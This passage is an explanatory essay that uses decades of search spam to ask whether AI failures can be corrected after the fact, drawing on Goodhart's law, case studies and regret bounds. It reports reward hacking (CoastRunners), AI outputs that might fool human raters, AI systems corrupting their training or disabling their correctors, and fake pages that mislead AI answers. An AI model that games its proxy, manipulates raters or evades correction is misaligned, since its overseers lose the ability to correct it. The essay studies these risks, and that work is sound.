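# Search Spam and Irreversible AI Failure: When Can Errors Be Corrected After the Fact?

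## What is being compared when AI failures are set beside search spam?

Search spam consists of web pages and links that people create to rank high in search results without helping the searcher. It is nearly as old as web search. Search engines rank pages by a computed score, so anyone who learns what raises the score can try to raise it. Search companies respond by changing how they calculate the score, spammers adapt, and the companies change it again. Meanwhile, people still run billions of searches a day.

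In debates about AI safety, some people treat the history of search spam as a precedent. AI developers also train their systems towards scores that are imperfect measures of what the developers want. If search companies have managed for decades with a flawed score by repairing it whenever it failed, perhaps AI developers can do the same. The usual objection is that a bad search result does little damage and leaves engineers free to fix it, whereas a failure of very capable AI might be permanent, or might disable the people who would correct it. This objection combines concerns about very large harm, permanent harm and loss of control, which are different things and easier to judge separately.

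### Ranking scores and Goodhart's law

A search engine computes a ranking score for each page it might show in answer to a query and puts the pages with the highest scores at the top. The searcher wants a useful page, but no program can measure usefulness directly. The score is therefore based on a proxy, which is something measurable that tends to accompany usefulness, such as how often the page contains the query word or how many other pages link to it.

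In a comment on Richard Ngo's LessWrong post *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on risks from advanced AI, describes an early search engine that looks for omelet recipes by counting how often each page contains the word "omelet". The true value, which he labels V, is whether the page has a tasty recipe, and the proxy, U, is the word count. At first the two correlate well enough. Pages about dogs seldom mention omelets, and although a few results only quote the proverb about breaking eggs, the searcher can scroll past them. Once the engine becomes popular, people selling Viagra have a reason to fill their pages with "omelet omelet omelet", which hardly anyone had done before. The designers had looked only at pages that already existed, but spammers search among all the pages they can imagine, and the ones with the highest word count look like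 this. Yudkowsky presents this as an abstract account of the fall of AltaVista, a leading search engine of the 1990s.

Goodhart's law is the general name for this pattern. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a relationship found in past statistics tends to break down when somebody starts using it to control events (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Goodhart's Curse*, an explanatory article on LessWrong, gives a banking example. Regulators require banks to hold a certain percentage of capital in reserve, accountants rearrange balance sheets to meet the exact definition, and the percentage becomes a worse guide to whether a bank is sound.

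Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the link between a proxy and its goal can fail. In regressional failure, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that happened to raise them. In extremal failure, extreme scores may come from conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. In causal failure, the person using the proxy breaks the link by intervening, and in adversarial failure, someone with different goals breaks it. Search spam is adversarial, though spammers often rely on extremal failure. For example, a page with "omelet" in every line repeats the word far more than the pages on which word count was a useful sign of a recipe.

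Spammers create large scoring errors on purpose, and a simple model shows why this matters so much. Write a page's score as u = v + d, where v is its true value and d is the error. Suppose v and d are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero. If both have a variance of 1, a page that scores 3 has an average true value of 1.5. If the error has a variance of 10 instead, a page that scores 11 has an expected true value of only 1. Error accounts for nearly all of that score, but the page's expected value is still above average, so sorting by score still helps. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the same additive model and finds only a weak form of the law when errors follow a bell curve. If very large errors are common enough (technically, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value), a higher score goes with a *lower*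 true value among the best-scoring options, and maximising the score damages the goal.

Modern scores are more complex than a word count, but they are still proxies. *It's Goog Enough*, a blog post that quotes internal Google presentations, includes the line "we hardly look at documents. We look at people." The idea, which the presentation calls a gross simplification, is that a document is probably good if searchers react well to it. Searchers' reactions are a closer proxy for usefulness than a word count is, but they don't measure it directly.

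Goodhart's law concerns the link between a measure and a goal, not how much is lost when that link breaks. The loss depends on what people rely on the measure to decide, and the order of web pages is a fairly low-stakes decision.

### Where AI resembles search, and where it does not

AI developers need proxies for the same reason search companies do. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of training a language model to be helpful. Judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human checking, which is expensive, so the company trains a second model to predict human preferences and uses its predictions as the target. *Measuring Goodhart's law* warns against optimising these predictions too much. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes one of the familiar failures of proxy targets, in which an AI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle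 endlessly collecting checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race.

It is an open question whether search spam and AI failures are alike in any deeper way. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) treats proxy failure as an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems, and opens by noting that the many known cases, from school testing to machine learning, might share a mechanism or might only look alike.

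In search, outsiders apply most of the pressure on the proxy and the ranking program just sorts, whereas in AI training the pressure comes from the system being built. *Goodhart's Curse* explains how this can happen without any ill will. An agent that looks for very high values of the proxy U will tend to land where U most exceeds the true value V, and a more capable agent, which searches more options, will find smaller flaws in U. Developers who repair the proxy are then working on the same system that finds its flaws.

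Yudkowsky wrote his omelet story to make a related point. His comment imagines an AI that outputs sentences, which a human operator rates from 1 to 100 for usefulness. The proxy is the operator's judgement. He argued that human judgement evolved to withstand persuasion by other humans, so a strong enough search for highly rated sentences will find ones that defeat it. An engineer can see at once that a page of "omelet omelet omelet" is junk, but in Yudkowsky's example the operator who should notice the problem is the person being fooled. Ngo agreed in reply. He hoped that debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, would raise the complexity of the arguments people can reliably assess for long enough to find something better, but he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

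### The argument from search

The optimistic argument is that a flawed proxy need not end in disaster as long as someone keeps fixing it. Spammers have attacked search ranking scores since the 1990s, but search companies have continually repaired the scores, and search remains useful.

A note that Willison (2007) posted on his blog goes further and describes spam as beneficial, "an evolutionary force" that drives better ranking methods. According to the note, spam created the opening for Google when AltaVista succumbed in 1997–98. This example is slightly awkward for the optimist because AltaVista did not fix its ranking score in time. Search survived because users could move to a competitor, so part of the repair took place outside AltaVista.

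The argument also does not depend on spammers losing. In January 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Lily Ray, a search marketing specialist, who called Google's results the worst she had seen in her 14-year career and said it felt as though the scammers were winning. Such complaints are evidence that spam is not a solved problem, but they are weaker evidence that search has at any point stopped being useful.

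The argument from search spam is attractive because it doesn't require foresight. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict when a proxy for a general-purpose AI will break, because nobody can write the true goal down in mathematics, and that developers must therefore limit how hard they optimise. Someone persuaded by the search precedent can agree that the break is unpredictable but conclude instead that developers should let the proxy break, notice the failure, and fix it.

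### The objection in five steps

The objection to the precedent is easier to examine as a numbered argument.

1. The harm from search spam is bounded.
2. People can reverse it.
3. Spam cannot disable the correction process that deals with it.
4. Some failures of advanced AI may lack one or more of these properties.
5. So success with spam is weak evidence about those failures.

Harm is *bounded* when it has a known limit that is small compared with everything at stake. A failure is *reversible* when people can restore the earlier state, or one about as good. Most everyday mishaps are both, so the two are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. If a link on a spam page installs malware that erases the only copy of someone's wedding photographs, the harm is bounded but irreversible. A software fault that sets every balance at a bank to zero puts everything customers hold there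 at stake, so the harm is not bounded, but staff can restore the accounts if they have intact backups.

In the bank example, recovery depended on staff, backups, and someone with permission to use them. These make up a *correction process*, meaning the people, tools and authority that detect an error, stop it and change the system so that it does not recur. A search company's correction process includes the engineers and software that find and demote spam, and the company's control over its ranking code. If the bank's fault had also destroyed the backups, or locked out everyone able to load them, a failure that seemed reversible would have persisted, which is why premise 3 is separate from premise 2.

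A *survivable error* is one that leaves the correction process able to act and enough of value left to protect. It need not be reversible. The owner of the lost photographs can still buy a backup drive, and the search company can still remove the page. Trial and error seems to require that mistakes be survivable, not that each one be fully undone.

The claim in step 5 that the evidence is weak can be explained with Bayes' rule. Let H be the hypothesis that developers could recover from even the worst failures of advanced AI, and let E be the fact that search companies have recovered from spam. Learning E multiplies the odds on H by P(E | H) / P(E | not H). If spam is bounded, reversible and unable to interfere with the correction process, then search companies would very probably have recovered from it whether or not H is true. Both probabilities are then high, so their ratio is close to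 1 and the odds barely change. An optimist may reply that E also reveals something about how persistent and inventive companies are when their product is under attack, and that this would carry over to AI. That pushes the ratio somewhat above 1, so E is weak evidence for H rather than no evidence.

Even if all five steps hold, they don't establish how likely a permanent AI failure is. The objection only removes a reason for confidence.

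For a stronger conclusion, critics usually add the *few-chances premise*, the claim that humanity will get only one or a few attempts at making very powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the single-attempt version. In a similar spirit, *Goodhart's Curse* remarks in a footnote that people would look back on certain flaws in an AI's goals as errors "if we survived". The few-chances premise is much stronger than premise 4, which requires only that one uncorrectable failure be possible. Premise 4 could hold even if developers first learned from a thousand correctable failures, but the few-chances premise rules out most of that practice.

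### Facts, theories and forecasts

People who disagree about this argument may be disagreeing about different kinds of claims. The claim that spam does bounded and reversible harm (premises 1 and 2) is factual, and can be checked against the record of the damage spam has done and how much of it companies have repaired. Premise 3 is partly factual, because the record can also show whether spam has disabled a search company's ability to respond. But no record can establish that spam "cannot" do this without an explanation of why control over web pages gives a spammer no control over the ranking code or the people who maintain it.

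Premise 4 is theoretical because it uses the word "may". To support it, a critic has to describe a coherent way in which an AI failure could exceed any small limit on damage, resist reversal or disable its correctors. If "may" were changed to "will", the premise would become a forecast about how capable the systems will be and how much access people will give them. The inference in step 5 is also theoretical, because someone could accept every premise about spam and AI and still dispute how much one field's record should count in another.

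The premise that there will be few chances to correct AI failures is a forecast, and much of it depends on how fast AI capabilities rise. In the discussion under Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019), one participant writes that leaving room for correction requires a relatively slow "takeoff", or rise in capabilities, because people need time to think and intervene. He expects a fast takeoff, so he regards any deviation that could appear late in the process as a problem. A reader who accepts his reasoning but expects a slow takeoff can be far more hopeful about correction.

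## How much harm does search spam do, and can it disable a search engine?

Premises 1 to 3 of the objection (spam does bounded harm, people can reverse the harm, and spam cannot disable the correction process) are roughly true for the search company, but searchers and website owners have sometimes suffered losses that no change in ranking could undo. The third premise has the strongest historical support, though more because of how companies build and run search engines than because of any limit on what spammers might do.

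### How search companies correct spam

Google detects spam with a mix of automated systems and human review, according to the spam policies it published in 2025. In *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*, Google wrote that it found more than 25 billion spammy pages a day and that its software recognised most of them unaided. Gary Illyes of Google now puts the number at 40 billion a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (2026). At that volume, a filter that missed one spam page in a million would still let 40,000 through every day. That leaves plenty for human reviewers and ordinary users to find, and Google uses the users' complaints to build new filters.

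Once Google has identified a site as spam, it can rank the site lower or leave it out of the results. Either software or an employee does this, and Google calls an employee's decision a manual action. The site stays on the web and loses only the visitors Google had been sending there.

Demoting one site doesn't affect other sites that use the same trick, so Google also changes its detection software and announces the larger changes as "spam updates". Some of these updates improve SpamBrain, Google's AI-based system for catching spam, according to company documentation included in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026). When the trick involves links, Google can cancel the benefit they gave. A site that loses its rank this way may not regain it by following Google's rules, because its earlier rank depended on those links.

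Spammers then look for something the new system misses. Many publish on other people's websites, through open comment forms or free hosting services. Search Engine Journal's *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* reports that in October 2026 Google extended its warnings about this to tools that let users publish generated content and web apps. In Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*, a consultant who helps demoted sites recover describes a cycle in which somebody finds a tactic that works, others share and copy it, and Google eventually builds something to stop it. The consultant says very few popular tactics have escaped a response, although some loopholes always remain.

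In April 2021 Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, remarked that platforms in effect reward a behaviour until businesses become too good at it, and then punish it. Paul Haahr, a veteran Google Search engineer, regards this as an evolutionary process. In replies collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2021), he wrote that intent doesn't really matter, since the behaviour arises because something rewards it.

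Haahr gave links as his example. Google's early engineers treated a link as a sign that a page was relevant or had a good reputation, which worked while people made links for their own reasons. Once website owners knew that Google counted links, they had a reason to make links that served no reader. Haahr expects the same to happen to any signal that optimisers come to understand, but he thinks the damage is greater when there is more "distance" between what the signal was meant to indicate and what people do to raise it. The distance is large for links, because people can buy them without earning a good reputation. By the same reasoning, page loading speed should remain more reliable as a signal, because the obvious way to raise it is to make the page load faster.

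If Haahr is right, a search company cannot end the process by identifying and excluding dishonest people. A shop owner who copies the layout of a competitor's successful page adds to the pressure on the ranking score without meaning to deceive anyone. Every new ranking rule also creates a new incentive, which helps explain why the work never ends.

### J.C. Penney's paid links

A search company can demote a site quickly but can be slow to notice that it should, as the case of J.C. Penney, an American department store chain, shows. For months, including the Christmas season of 2010, J.C. Penney ranked at or near the top of Google's results for searches as varied as "dresses", "bedding" and "furniture". For "Samsonite carry on luggage" it ranked above Samsonite's own website. The New York Times asked a search specialist to find out why. He found about two thousand pages that linked to J.C.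 Penney using phrases like these, many of them on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. Somebody had paid for links, but the company denied authorising them.

The newspaper took its findings to Google before publishing them. On the evening of 9 February 2011, Google began to demote J.C. Penney's site by hand. The site ranked first for "living room furniture" at 7 p.m. and 68th by 9 p.m., according to The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney’s Google search secrets* (2011). In the Samsonite search it dropped from first to 71st, also within two hours. J.C. Penney dismissed SearchDex, its search marketing consultancy.

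The penalty lasted 90 days. Search Engine Land's *90 Days Later, J.C. Penney Regains Its Google Rankings* reports that Matt Cutts, then the head of Google's web spam team, confirmed this in a webchat. On 10 May, 90 days after 9 February, the store was in Google's top ten for only 24 of the roughly 2,000 phrases that the firm SEO Clarity tracked. Soon afterwards it was in the top ten for 899. Search Engine Land noticed that the restored results still showed old page addresses, which J.C. Penney was by then replacing. This suggests that the site returned because Google had lifted the penalty, rather than because its software had ranked the site afresh on its merits. The recovery was incomplete, since the store remained outside the top 50 for "furniture".

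Searchers lost very little, since someone who wanted a suitcase still reached a shop that sold suitcases. Competing shops probably lost more, because a study by the advertising network Chitika had found that the first result received 34 percent of Google's traffic, about twice the share of the second. Google could put the results back in order, but nobody compensated competitors for the sales they had missed, so the harm was only partly reversible even in this mild case.

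It is also unclear whether the penalty hurt J.C. Penney. The company reported online sales of $376 million, up 6.6 percent from the same period a year earlier, according to Search Engine Watch's *JCPenney’s Google Penalty Up, So Are Profits*. J.C. Penney had said that only 7 percent of its online traffic came from unpaid search results. Overstock.com, another retailer that Google penalised, reported a 5 percent fall in sales. Companies that lose little from a penalty still have much of their original reason to cheat.

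Google demoted the site about two hours after learning of the problem. The *latency* of the correction process, meaning the time between an error and the change that stops it recurring, was far longer. The links had worked for months before a newspaper exposed them, and Google did not release Penguin, a broad ranking change aimed at link schemes, until April 2012, fourteen months after the exposure. Search could tolerate that delay because each day of it did so little harm.

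### Is correction keeping up?

One high-profile penalty is weak evidence of how well the process works overall. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed it for a year in a part of search that attracts a lot of spam. They wrote 7,392 queries like "best headphones" and "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first did this in August 2022, then roughly every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates in that period. For comparison, they ran the same queries through ChatNoir, a simple research engine that searches a fixed collection of popular web pages.

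They looked especially at affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader follows them and buys something. Honest reviewers may use these links, but the links also reward people who work on ranking a page highly instead of testing the products. Affiliate links appeared in 29 percent of the results on Startpage, 42 percent on Bing and 41 percent on DuckDuckGo, compared with 18 percent on ChatNoir and only 2.35 percent in the web collection as a whole. On the commercial engines, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. The researchers also sorted the most frequent websites by hand and judged 9 percent of them to be spam on Startpage, 23 percent on Bing and 31 percent on DuckDuckGo.

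These results do not show that ChatNoir is the better search engine. It found fewer reviews, and it has the advantage that nobody designs pages to rank well on it. On Haahr's account, a signal stays informative as long as nobody has a reason to exploit it. The spam percentages also depend on the judgement of the two people who labelled the sites, who sometimes disagreed about whether a site was a magazine, a content farm or plain spam.

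Changes over time are more informative. Bevendorff and colleagues considered whether the search engines were losing to spam, winning, or alternately gaining and losing ground, and found mostly the last. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of a Google update, and pages full of affiliate links then slowly regained ground until the next update. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70 percent, though the researchers could not tell whether Microsoft had caused this or had benefited from Google's updates. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the beginning, although the study's introduction says that search engines seem to be losing the "cat-and-mouse game". On every engine, however, the vocabulary of the results had become more repetitive.

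*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), which used a different set of queries, also found that results changed a lot but improved little. It compared Google's results for the same queries in October 2023 and March 2024. On average, only 35.7 percent of the pages returned for a query in October were still there in March. Google completed three core updates (general changes to ranking) and two spam updates during the study, yet the average quality of the websites hardly changed. This does not show that the updates were useless, because a few bad queries could have improved a lot without changing the average much. The result is also what we would expect if Google had to keep working just to hold quality steady.

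Some kinds of search spam can be corrected after the fact. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) counted illicit advertising texts, many of them for gambling, that promoters had placed in search results by exploiting the pages of reputable websites. In November 2022 it found 6.9 million of these texts on Google and about 459,000 on Bing. A year later Google still had 5.1 million, roughly a quarter fewer, while Bing had 672. The number of separate contact details in Google's results rose from about 20,000 to 32,000, so the fall in texts did not mean fewer advertisers. Bing's figures suggest that the spam left on Google could also have been removed.

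Google has since begun to announce corrections more often. Its list of ranking updates shows one spam update in 2025 and four in 2026, which began on 24 March, 24 June, 18 August and 24 September. The gaps between them shrank from 92 days to 55 and then to 37. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google explains the increase by saying that people are publishing much more new material, including a growing amount of poor-quality AI-generated text, and that it is using AI to catch more of it. The shorter gaps might therefore mean that Google is correcting spam faster, or only that there is more spam to correct.

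The time Google takes to apply an update is also a poor guide to latency. *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts the March 2026 spam update, which took 19.5 hours, with the September one, which took 13 days and 16 hours. Neither figure includes the time spammers had been using a trick before Google had a remedy ready. Google would not disclose what share of searches the September update affected, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much it achieved.

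### Spam in AI-written answers

AI-written answers are a new target for spammers. AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes from web pages, now appear at the top of many Google results. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily someone could mislead such tools. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published an article on his own little-visited website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, which included an invented contest in South Dakota. AI tools, including ChatGPT, then repeated his claims.

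Germain chose a subject that no accurate page covered, so his success doesn't show that anybody could change the answer to a common medical question. But it illustrates how AI-written summaries can make a familiar kind of spam more persuasive. A page at the top of an ordinary results list still appears beside nine others, under its own address. A summary can state the same page's claim as fact, and a reader who never sees the source is less likely to notice that it is one man's website.

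Google's 2025 policies defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems in order to rank highly. In May 2026, Google reworded the definition to also cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses. According to *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), Google described the new wording as a clarification of rules it already enforced. Meanwhile, companies sell paid mentions and places in "best of" lists to clients who want AI systems to recommend them. The consultant writing in Search Engine Journal believes Google has already made lists in which companies promote themselves less effective in AI Overviews. This is one practitioner's research, and it is too early to call the problem either solved or out of control.

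### When a search result does serious harm

Most of the harm described so far is wasted time and lost trade, but spam can do worse. *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of research on the subject, notes that spammers lure people to pages carrying malware as well as to pages full of advertisements. The damage from malware may be unrelated to the importance of the original search.

In July 2025, someone at an organisation searched Bing for "ManageEngine OpManager", a program that monitors computer networks, and reached a convincing copy of a legitimate download page. The installer there installed both OpManager and Bumblebee, a program that gives intruders a way into a network. The DFIR Report's *Flash Alert* (2025), written by investigators of computer intrusions, points out that people who search for such tools tend to be IT staff. The person who ran this installer had administrator privileges,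 so the intruders gained them too.

About five hours later they installed a second remote-control program and then created administrator accounts. Over the next two days they copied the network's password database, broke into a backup server and sent more than 75 gigabytes of data to a computer in Ukraine, according to The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware*. Just under 44 hours after the first infection, they encrypted the organisation's files with Akira ransomware. They also deleted the snapshots Windows keeps for restoring earlier versions of files. Two days later they returned and encrypted another part of the network. At a second organisation, whose case the Swiss company Swisscom handled, the intruders went from infection to ransomware in only nine hours.

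If a search company took nine hours to notice the fake download page, it would have been too late for that second victim, even if it could then demote the page instantly. The security firm Cyjax had already described the campaign in May 2025, when the fake pages offered different programs. In October another firm, Zscaler, documented a similar trap on Bing for people looking for Ivanti software, though the same group may or may not have been responsible. The method kept working for months, whatever Microsoft did about individual pages.

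Premise 2 is therefore false for some victims. An organisation may be able to rebuild its computers, but it cannot take back data that thieves have copied. Whether premise 1 holds depends on whose stakes one counts. The attack threatened much of what the organisation had, and the intruders deliberately damaged its means of recovery, so to the organisation it looked much like the sort of failure that critics fear from AI. But it was a small event compared with everything people use search for, and Bing carried on as before. Society can survive search spam partly because its worst effects have so far fallen on separate victims, a few at a time. Nothing about search guarantees that this will continue.

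Two other findings suggest that search results can sometimes have high stakes. Bevendorff and colleagues mention a user study by Schultheiß and colleagues in which heavily optimised medical websites came across as less expert. They also cite Epstein and Robertson, whose experiments, published in 2015, showed that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters. An election result is hard to reverse and affects everyone. However, Epstein and Robertson arranged the rankings themselves on a mock search engine. Their work shows what control over rankings might do, but it doesn't establish whether any spammer has had enough control to matter.

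Correcting spam can also do harm. Search Engine Land's *Google June 2026 spam update done rolling out* (2026) says that some sites that never spammed will always get caught. The consultant in Search Engine Journal has seen dozens of sites that had only experimented with doubtful tactics suffer almost as badly as outright spammers. Google says that a site may need many months to recover after it complies with the rules, because Google's automated systems have to detect that the improvement has lasted. A small publisher with salaries to pay may not be able to wait that long, though a large retailer can.

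Foundem, a British price-comparison website, lost most of its Google rankings in June 2006, days after its launch. Its founders say that one of Google's automatic spam filters had penalised it. Google lifted the penalty more than three years later, and the site closed in 2016. The case is contested, and the penalty may not have been an error, since the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service over rival comparison sites. It is also unclear how much the lost years contributed to the closure. But restoring Foundem's ranking could not give it the customers it might have won in the meantime. Such losses limit how much a search company can gain by acting against spam faster, because a filter that acts sooner and on less evidence will also demote more innocent sites.

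### Can spammers disable the correction process?

AltaVista is the closest example of a search engine that spam destroyed. Willison blamed spam for its fall in a 2007 note, but only in passing and without measurements, and AltaVista had other troubles. It changed owners several times, and for a while its owners tried to turn it into a general web portal. It also stayed open until Yahoo closed it in 2013. Nothing suggests that spammers ever took control of the ranking system from AltaVista's engineers. At most, spam made the results worse and drove users to Google.

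This still matters for premise 3, because a company that loses its users eventually loses the money to pay the people who fight spam. Spam can therefore slowly disable one company's correction process. *Google's Paul Haahr* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2019) reports Haahr's 2019 comment that Google had treated spam-fighting as a competitive advantage since the early days, and adds that Google's founders at first believed their engine was immune. Willison wrote that new search companies should pray for spam to give them a second opening like the one Google had, but nineteen years after that note, spam has not brought Google down.

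Google itself caused one of the most complete failures in its history. The company keeps a list of websites that may install malware and puts a warning beside them in its results. On 31 January 2009 someone mistakenly added a forward slash to the list as a web address. Google's software treated the slash as matching every web address, so every result carried a warning that the site might harm the user's computer. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, wrote on the company's blog that on-call engineers had found the fault and restored the previous version of the list. The problem lasted about 40 minutes for any one user.

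A protective system had failed across all of Google at once, which is more than any spammer has managed. The failure did little lasting damage because engineers could still access the system and had an earlier version to restore. Google has not always recovered so quickly. Its public list also records two unexplained ranking faults, one lasting 26 days from 5 October 2023 and the other more than four days in August 2024.

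Outsiders have shut down an anti-spam operation, though in email rather than search. Blue Security was an Israeli company whose software sent a complaint to the advertiser's website whenever a member received spam. It had around half a million members, so an advertiser who kept sending spam could expect many complaints. In May 2006 a spammer known as PharmaMaster sent threatening messages to the members and used large numbers of computers to overwhelm the company's website with traffic. When Blue Security redirected visitors to its blog, the traffic overwhelmed the blogging company too. Within about two weeks Blue Security gave up its anti-spam service, saying it did not want to draw others into an escalating conflict.

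Blue Security's defences depended on a few servers that anybody on the internet could attack, and the company was too small to absorb the attack. A large search engine has far more spare capacity, and its main protection is the separation between the pages it ranks and the software that ranks them. A spammer can publish any page, but the ranking software only scores it. Publishing the page gives the spammer no access to Google's computers and no authority over Google's staff, who can change the ranking rules whenever they like, usually without telling the spammer how. An intruder might break into a search company by other means, but that attack would not depend on a page's rank.

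The separation is imperfect because spammers can influence the information that the correction process relies on. For example, if Google builds filters from user feedback, spammers can send false complaints about a competitor. AI-written answers weaken the separation a little further, because the text of a page can now shape what the search engine tells the user. Even so, Germain's hot dog article changed some answers but did not limit the ability of engineers at Google and OpenAI to change their systems in response.

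Rival search engines offer a further safeguard when one company's correction fails, because their mistakes differ. In the study of illicit advertisements, only 13.54 percent of the texts that the researchers found on Bing also appeared on Google, so a searcher who met one of them on Bing would often have avoided it by switching. But Startpage relays Google's results, and Bevendorff and colleagues found DuckDuckGo's results extremely similar to Bing's, so someone who tries all four may be consulting only two independent engines.

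## Does continual correction work only where errors are survivable?

Trial and error works only for a learner that survives its errors, but there are other ways to learn. Learning theory, the part of computer science that studies how well a program can perform while it is still learning what works, has precise versions of both points. Its results support continual correction when every mistake does little harm, as in search ranking. When a single mistake can be irreversible, fixing errors as they appear is not enough, although a learner can sometimes still succeed if it can ask for help and can tell when it needs to.

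### Regret

Suppose a program chooses between two routes for a delivery van. Route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 40, but the program isn't given these times and has to try both. If it picks B on 10 of its first 1,000 trips, the van is on the road 100 minutes longer than if it had always taken A. Those 100 minutes are the program's *regret*, which in learning theory means how much worse a learner does than a reference policy (here, always taking A) while it learns.

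The usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of decisions. A hundred minutes of regret over 1,000 trips averages six seconds a trip, and that average keeps falling towards zero if the program tries B less and less often. A program can meet this standard and still make mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

In this example the van always comes back, and a bad choice never wastes more than ten minutes. If route B crossed a weak bridge, the program might discover this only by losing the van. Most proofs in learning theory exclude such cases, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes how. Theorists often assume that someone periodically returns the learner to its starting point, or that the learner can get from any situation to any other. Some instead measure regret only from wherever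 the learner has ended up. By that measure, a program that has lost its only van is performing perfectly, because no choice of route can now improve its results.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that continual correction should be enough in *low-stakes* situations, which he defines as those where we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters then, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly for a while when the world changes, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

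The definition also restricts what AI systems can do. If any system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from humans, retraining might come too late. So in a low-stakes setting, errors must be small and the correction process must keep working.

Christiano turned this into a mathematical target. The total loss should exceed that of an aligned AI, meaning one that acts as its developers would want, by at most O(ρk√T).

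- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any one decision can matter. It is the largest possible difference in value between two choices, assuming the AI behaves well ever afterwards.
- k is the latency, counted in decisions. The system makes about k further decisions before developers can retrain it on the results of any given one.
- O(…) means "at most some fixed multiple of". The examples below take the multiple to be 1.

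The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before a correction takes effect. The square root reflects learning, since making a hundred times as many decisions increases the loss only tenfold. We can see what the target allows by assigning one unit of value to each decision, which puts 10,000 units at stake over 10,000 decisions.

| Most one decision can matter (ρ) | Latency (k) | Decisions (T) | Loss allowed (ρk√T) | Compared with everything at stake |
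| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 times as much |

The top two rows illustrate the optimist's case. Mistakes continue throughout, but over a million decisions they reduce the value by at most 1 percent. In the third row, developers take ten times as long to respond, and the guarantee disappears even though no decision matters more than before. A longer run would restore it, because with a latency of 100 the loss over a million decisions is at most 10 percent.

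In the bottom row, one decision can lose everything, and the bound is far larger than the total that anyone could lose. The bound therefore gives no evidence either way about whether a disaster will happen. If ρ stayed at 10,000, the bound would become informative after more than ten billion decisions. But if a single decision can forfeit the value of all the later ones, ρ grows along with T. Setting ρ equal to T makes the bound kT√T, which is larger than T however long the system runs, so the bound never becomes informative.

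Christiano measures ρ assuming that the AI behaves well afterwards, so ρ includes any damage that later good behaviour could not repair. A permanent loss, such as the lost wedding photographs, is therefore compatible with the low-stakes setting if it is small enough.

### What the low-stakes argument leaves out

Christiano proves his claim only for an idealised case. He shows that the total loss equals the sum of the losses from the individual decisions. If the learning problem is "convex", which roughly means that a training method making small improvements cannot get stuck at a poor solution, a standard theorem keeps that sum within his target. Training neural networks is not a convex problem. For this case he argues heuristically that a training method too weak to find the best solution would also hold back the aligned AI, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training could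 find. He thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this and said he would change his mind if the evidence went the other way.

The proof also assumes that developers can measure exactly how good each decision was, which they can't, partly because some consequences take years to appear. Goodhart's law therefore applies in low-stakes settings too. Christiano chose to study low-stakes settings because they remove the danger of rare disasters and leave the problem of finding a good objective. Someone who argues from the history of search spam still has to explain who will notice that the proxy has failed.

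He also thinks a low-stakes setting can go badly wrong. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people could not understand what AI systems were doing, things might still gradually deteriorate without any single decision mattering much. People could correct each step, but nobody would see a reason to. So small, survivable errors are not enough for continual correction to work, whether or not they are necessary.

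### Why a falling error rate may not be enough

Two hypothetical learners each risk an irreversible catastrophe in every round. Given survival to round t, the slow learner's chance of catastrophe in that round is 1/(t+1) and the fast learner's is 1/(t+1)². From round 1 to round 9, the slow learner's risk falls from one in two to one in ten, and the fast learner's from one in four to one in a hundred.

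To find the chance of surviving many rounds, multiply the chances of surviving each one. For the slow learner this gives

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T+1) = 1/(T+1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. After 1,000 rounds the chance of survival is about 0.1 percent, and it tends to zero. For the fast learner, the product is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (T+2)/(2(T+1)),

which tends to one half.

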